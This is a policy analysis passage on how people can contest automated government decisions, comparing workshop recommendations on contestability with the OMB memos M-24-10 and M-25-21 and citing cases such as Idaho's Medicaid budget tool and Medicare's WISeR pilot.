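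Even a careful official who relies on an incomplete summary of the evidence is likely to repeat its mistakes. In one project, the Department of Veterans Affairs automated the collection of evidence for veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. Software pulled blood pressure readings and medication records from the department's files into a summary sheet for claims staff. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that the readings on the sheets were incomplete, and that 27% of the claims reviewed contained inaccurate and inconsistent determinations. The workshop report gives no error rate for claims that staff handled without the software, so it is unclear how many of these errors the automation caused.

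Human review is a better safeguard when the reviewer can see the original records and hear from the person affected. A veteran who knew about the summary sheet could point out that it omitted his three highest readings. An official who checked the decision only against the sheet would approve it.

### Testing a system and being ready to abandon it

Several of the recommendations are meant to catch such faults before people have to appeal. Recommendations 4 and 5 call for including the people a system will affect at every stage, along with operators, decision makers and lawyers who handle appeals. In Idaho, no one discovered that the system was using factors it should not have considered until recipients became involved. The settlement now requires the state to consult them. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities describes plans for parents and adults with disabilities to rate three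 candidate assessment tools.

Fair public participation is hard to arrange. For *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants after showing them a video of an imagined "contestable" camera car, a vehicle that uses image sensors to collect data for the city. The researchers concluded that public participation has problems of representation, and that cities need more capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. Landau and colleagues address representation by asking agencies to make a special effort to include disabled people and those who speak little English.

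Under Recommendation 6, agencies should test on real cases whether people can contest a system's decisions, both before they use the system and after any significant change. Nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system. An agency could, for example, put a wrong answer into a set of sample files, give volunteers the resulting letters, and count how many find the mistake and get it corrected. Such a test would have exposed the problem with the 286 questions early.

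Recommendation 7 concerns the obstacles people face before the hearing, such as confusing forms, short deadlines and time away from work. Landau and colleagues want agencies to simplify their procedures and make them equally usable by people of different languages, incomes and levels of education. Amsterdam's existing parking system, as Alfrink and colleagues describe it, is an example of an easier procedure. Drivers have six weeks to appeal a fine on a website that shows the photographs of their car, and a separate service will object on their behalf for free. A parking fine is much simpler to dispute than a care assessment, but a longer deadline and access to the evidence would help with both.

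Under Recommendation 3, designers should always consider not using automation at all, and they must build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using it if people can't contest its decisions well enough. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that stopping is very hard once an agency has spent a lot on development.

They do not define "sufficiently", however. They write that how contestable a system must be depends on the domain, and that designers should understand the level required, but they offer no way to measure it and no threshold for taking the off-ramp. The number of challenges is a poor substitute, because many challenges can mean that the system is bad or that appealing is easy, and few can mean that people are satisfied or that they gave up when they couldn't find a lawyer. The test with planted mistakes would be more informative, though someone would still have to decide how many volunteers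 need to succeed.

### Contracts, secrecy and expertise

Agencies buy most of these systems from contractors, who may refuse to reveal how they work. Under Recommendation 11, contracts must require contestability as a core feature, and vendors must not be able to use trade secrets to block a challenge. The workshop summary suggests that an agency either own the intellectual property or have a licence that lets it reveal the details relevant to explaining a decision. Agencies rarely do this. If Idaho had secured the right to share the questionnaire's manual before choosing the questionnaire, there would have been no dispute over it in 2023. An agency that doesn't secure ownership can also get stuck with a vendor, because switching would mean building a new model from scratch.

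Vendors have an interest in keeping competitors from copying their work, and some may charge more or decline to bid if they must disclose it. Landau and colleagues concede that a system's logic may not always help someone challenge a decision, but they argue that a claim of secrecy should not settle that question in advance.

Recommendation 12 extends these demands to states and private scoring companies. Federal officials can enforce it through their power to approve and oversee programs. Federal money pays for most home care under Medicaid, and officials could have asked Idaho how people would contest its budgets before that money went into the scheme. This would be quicker than a lawsuit, but only if the officials knew what to ask.

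Recommendations 13 to 16 are meant to give them that knowledge. The government should develop its own experts and set up central training, including for the judges who hear appeals. A judge who understands how a scoring tool can fail is less likely to treat its output as the legal test. Agencies should share what they learn, so that another state considering Idaho's questionnaire would hear about the dispute over the manual. Everyone from the agency head to the caseworker should understand what a system can do. Officials should also be clear about whether they want to enrol more people in a program or fewer, because otherwise they may disagree about whether a tool that reduces enrolment is a success.

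Recommendation 17 advises agencies to gain experience first on low-risk systems, meaning ones that do not harm anyone if they malfunction. The Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability applications that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. This model nearly meets the definition, because a deserving applicant it overlooks can presumably still succeed through the ordinary process. But initial claims took 218 days on average in 2023, so being overlooked can still harm applicants by delaying their benefits.

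### Challenges written by machine

Recommendation 10 calls for research on several questions, including what Landau and colleagues call "out-of-control" contestability. Their example is AI bots flooding an agency with comments when it consults the public about a new rule. They raise this as a risk and give no evidence of how often it happens.

An agency can group thousands of similar comments and answer their arguments together, but it has to decide each appeal on the facts of the individual case. A sharp increase in appeals, even if all were genuine, could therefore make everyone wait longer, including people who have lost the care they depend on.

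But a language model could also help the people the current process fails. Someone with ten days to respond and no lawyer, who, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, struggles to argue on paper, could have a model draft the appeal. If an agency rejected appeals because a machine wrote them, these people would lose the only help they have. The agency would do better to check whether the facts in an appeal are true.

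If appeals took less effort to write, Recommendation 3 would also be harder to carry out. When the number of challenges doubles, the system may have got worse, or people may have found it easier to write an appeal. Agencies would learn more from the share of appeals that succeed, provided the judges are willing to hear evidence the algorithm ignored.

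## How federal AI rules compare with the recommendations

Federal agencies would have to change their procedures to follow most of the recommendations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management guidance to agencies, can order many of those changes. On 28 March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued M-24-10, a memo on agencies' use of AI. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced that memo with M-25-21.

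### What an OMB memo can do

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls the memos "intermediate instruments". The memos turn a president's broad principles into steps an agency can follow, but are general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who oversees compliance and reports to OMB.

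If an agency ignores a memo, its own officials or OMB can step in. A veteran whose benefits the agency has cut cannot enforce either memo in court. He would have to rely on the statutes that provide his benefits and on his right to due process, which no memo can take away.

The memos also cover less than the recommendations do, because they apply to federal agencies and so would not have applied to Idaho's Budget Tool or Michigan's MiDAS. In their June 2024 Lawfare article, *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and Dempsey list guidance that federal departments issued after M-24-10, including advice from the Department of Health and Human Services to states that administer public benefits. Recommendation 12 goes further and would make contestability a requirement for those states.

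Both memos also apply only to AI. The definition excludes no system for being too simple, so it covers logistic regression, as Friedler and Selbst point out. But it leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. Two agencies could set hours of care with nearly identical formulas, and OMB's safeguards would apply only to the agency that had fitted its formula to data.

### What M-24-10 required

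M-24-10, or OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had a category called rights-impacting AI. This was AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to put minimum practices in place for it or stop using it, unless they had an extension or a waiver. They had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Four other practices bear directly on contestability:

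- The agency had to describe the system in plain language in a public inventory, and give timely notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on it and were likely to feel its effects.
- When the use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to tell the person, say how to contact it and mention any right to appeal.
- Where practicable, a human had to consider the case of anyone who wanted to contest the outcome, and provide a remedy if appropriate.
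- Where practicable, people had to be able to opt out and deal with a human instead.

At airports, for example, travellers could decline facial recognition without losing their place in line, according to DataGuidance. People could not opt out of AI that an agency used solely to detect fraud, but the agency still had to notify them if the AI led it to deem a transaction fraudulent.

Under these rules, the loan applicant with a score of 580 would have learned that AI contributed to the denial of her loan and, if the program allowed appeals, that she could appeal. She might not have learned that the score included a debt she had already paid. The main text of the memo required no explanations beyond those agencies already had to give, which falls short of Recommendation 1.

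### Whether the recommendations influenced the memo

OMB issued memo M-24-10 four weeks after the organisers published their recommendations. Tufts University reports that the memo included several of them and that these had also appeared in other reports. Landau and Dempsey were pleased to find some of their ideas in it and acknowledged that they were "probably not the only source".

The White House's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) came out in November, almost three months before the workshop, and already provided for notice to affected people, human review and an opt-out. Friedler and Selbst trace these provisions further back, to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House science office published in October 2022. Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to draw on the Blueprint, and M-24-10 repeats some of the Blueprint's wording, including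 "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to appeal. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, and so knows the history first-hand but also has a stake in it. Readers can check the shared wording by comparing the two documents.

If the workshop influenced OMB, the clearest signs are probably in the changes between the draft and final memos, two of which fit the recommendations. In the final memo, OMB told agencies to inform people of any right to appeal, where the draft had mentioned only a way to request "timely remediation". OMB also asked agencies to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, not just that it was a good fit. This is close to Recommendation 3, which calls on designers to consider not automating.

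Other changes weakened the rules. OMB added "where practicable" to the duty to provide human review. The draft covered AI that served as "a basis" for a decision, but the final version covered only AI that served as "a principal basis", which makes it easier for an agency to argue that decision support falls outside the rules.

Many others were also lobbying OMB. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) lists comments on the draft from half a dozen groups. Staff from the White House science office attended the workshop, so the organisers' ideas reached government directly. Those ideas probably strengthened the case for safeguards that OMB had already proposed, but the evidence does not show that any provision came from them alone.

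### What the organisers found missing

The full workshop report, *Challenging the Machine*, makes three criticisms of M-24-10. The most important is that OMB did not make contestability a criterion for designing systems. An agency could therefore buy a system first and add an appeals process later, when its staff might be unable to find out which entry had lowered someone's score.

The other two concern vendors. OMB advised agencies to obtain documents about a product's capabilities, known limits and training data sources, but did not require agencies to share these with the people affected. The list also omitted the model itself, and OMB let agencies without access to the model test it by sending queries and examining the answers. That may be enough to estimate an error rate. But an official without access to the model can rerun a case without a disputed entry, as Recommendation 8 would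 allow, only if the vendor still runs the same version.

M-25-21 has the same gaps. It repeats the advice on testing a model the agency cannot see. Its procurement advice also covers capabilities, limits and the source of the data, but not the model itself.

### What OMB changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 soon after taking office, and on 23 January 2025 ordered OMB to revise M-24-10 within 60 days. OMB could not simply withdraw it, because laws from 2020 and 2022 also called for guidance on agencies' use of AI. In March, a coalition including the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep the notice provisions.

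The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, high-impact AI. The practices compare as follows:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, plus notice to people likely to feel the effects | Public inventory, updated at least once a year |
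| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review | Where practicable, with a remedy if appropriate | Timely review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public involvement | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must accept feedback from users and the public, where appropriate |
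| Discrimination | Agencies must test for disparities between groups and reduce harmful ones | Agencies must monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law |
| Non-compliant AI | Agencies must stop using it | Agencies must stop using it |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

Friedler and Selbst found surprising continuity. The definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems all stayed in place after a change of president. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that the new memo narrowed people's remedies. This is compatible with Friedler and Selbst's account, since they also noticed that notice and opt-out had gone, and took this as a shift from individual rights towards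 managing risk. The losses matter more than the continuity to someone trying to contest a decision, because most of what OMB kept is internal work by officials.

Langevin overstates the change in places. M-25-21 still calls for timely human review as well as appeals, and the earlier promise of review already had many qualifications. The test for waivers has the same wording in both memos, although Langevin describes the new one as more permissive. A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

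Losing notice does more damage than losing the opt-out. A person who had no chance to opt out can still contest the decision, but she can't contest the machine's part in it if she doesn't know a machine was involved. She may spend her appeal arguing about the facts of her case when the fault lies in the model. OMB dropped M-24-10's notice requirement after it had been in force for only about four months.

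M-25-21's exemption for pilots is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 6, which says that nobody in a test should end up worse off than under the old system. A pilot may decide real cases, but the memo requires the usual safeguards only "where practicable". When possible, agencies must let people opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

Agencies can also now more easily miss faults that no individual can see, such as the racial disparity in tax audits. M-24-10 required agencies to compare how well a model performed for different groups. Agencies now look for effects that may break the law under M-25-21, and Friedler and Selbst note that the administration no longer accepts that unequal effects alone can make a practice illegal.

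One sentence in the new memo says that agencies' policies should favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This is closer to the organisers' position than anything in the old minimum practices, and it resembles Recommendation 2. But it is an aim for internal policy, and an agency can ignore it and still use the model.

### Contracts and trade secrets

OMB issued separate memos on buying AI, M-24-18 in September 2024 and M-25-22 alongside M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst quote the provisions that link these memos to the main ones. In M-24-18, OMB told agencies to make sure the AI they bought complied with the practices in M-24-10, and M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the practices in M-25-21.

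This partly meets Recommendation 11, which calls for contracts to require contestability as a core feature. An agency should not sign a contract that makes human review of a high-impact system impossible. But a contract that follows the minimum practices gives people no more protection than those practices do, and since 2025 they have not required agencies to tell a person that AI contributed to a refusal.

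The minimum practices in the two main memos also do not forbid vendors to use trade secrets to block a challenge. Both memos advise agencies to secure rights to government data and avoid dependence on one vendor, which would make switching vendors easier. They also tell agencies to share the code of AI made specially for them, unless a contract prevents it. Idaho's dispute over the questionnaire manual arose from this kind of secrecy, and a federal agency could end up in a similar dispute without breaking the rule on sharing code.

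### Plans, waivers and the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the new minimum practices. Most published plans for doing so in September and October 2025. Langevin looked at four of these in March 2026 and found very different levels of preparation:

- The Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and a process for assessing and tracking waivers. It did not disclose whether it had granted any.
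- The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, had a team to review possible high-impact uses. It did not disclose any waivers either.
- The Department of Labor expected to grant no waivers and had a form for assessing each system's risks.
- The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency in the justice system, also expected no waivers, but was still writing its policy on how to grant and track them.

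These plans show what agencies intended before the deadline, but not whether they met it. They warrant caution because Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required of agencies under earlier AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventories, although they were evidently using machine learning.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a system OMB presumes to be high-impact is not. An agency that has none must say so publicly. An advocate could use these summaries to find out which safeguards an agency had set aside. But the memo does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments, which would give more detail about how a system might go wrong. Canada requires publication of its equivalent, according to Friedler and Selbst.

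### A test case in Medicare

Langevin is particularly concerned about WISeR, a model meant to test whether AI and other technology can speed up prior authorisation in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people. Prior authorisation is the process of approving a treatment before the patient receives it, and WISeR covers services that officials consider vulnerable to fraud, waste or inappropriate use. If the software wrongly flags a request, a patient could wait longer for care she needs or not get it.

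OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for allocating care in public insurance. CMS could argue that WISeR does not qualify, for example because a clinician makes the final decision. That should not be enough, since under M-25-21 AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If the clinician almost always follows the software, the case is much like that of the loan officer and the score of 580.

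The agency might instead try to exempt WISeR as a pilot. It would have to show that the program was limited in scale and duration, and the memo does not define either limit. If WISeR were exempt, the agency would have to follow the minimum practices only where practicable.

If neither argument succeeds, a patient should get timely human review and a chance to appeal. Medicare could provide both by extending an existing appeals process. But M-25-21 would not require anyone to tell the patient that software had flagged her request. The reviewer might also let the software's criteria replace the legal test, and neither OMB memo includes an equivalent of Recommendation 9 in its minimum practices.

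### The cost of the safeguards

The Trump administration justified a lighter memo by arguing that procedure had held agencies back. In a White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI.

Delay can hurt the people the safeguards are for. Delaying a tool that helps staff quickly approve the clearest disability claims, for example, would make applicants wait longer. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a program called REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Spending a year on assessments and consultation before launching such a program could result in preventable deaths. Langevin worries about the model's opacity and its use of race, but also lists the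 chance of missing at-risk veterans among its risks.

Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, but the minimum practices apply only to those with serious effects on people's rights or safety, which limits the burden.

*Challenging the Machine* argues that challenges reveal systemic errors, so an agency that makes decisions easy to challenge learns sooner when its system is faulty. This could also save money, as Michigan's experience with MiDAS and Idaho's with its budget tool suggest. But both cases went badly wrong, so they cannot show whether the safeguards would pay for themselves across all the systems that agencies use.

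The safeguards also differ greatly in cost. An opt-out can be expensive because the agency has to keep enough staff to handle cases by hand. Notice of an adverse decision might take one more sentence in a letter the agency has to send anyway. M-25-21 dropped both, but kept the impact assessment and added a cost analysis and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. Notice would probably lead to more appeals, which cost money but are how an agency finds out about mistakes its own tests have missed.
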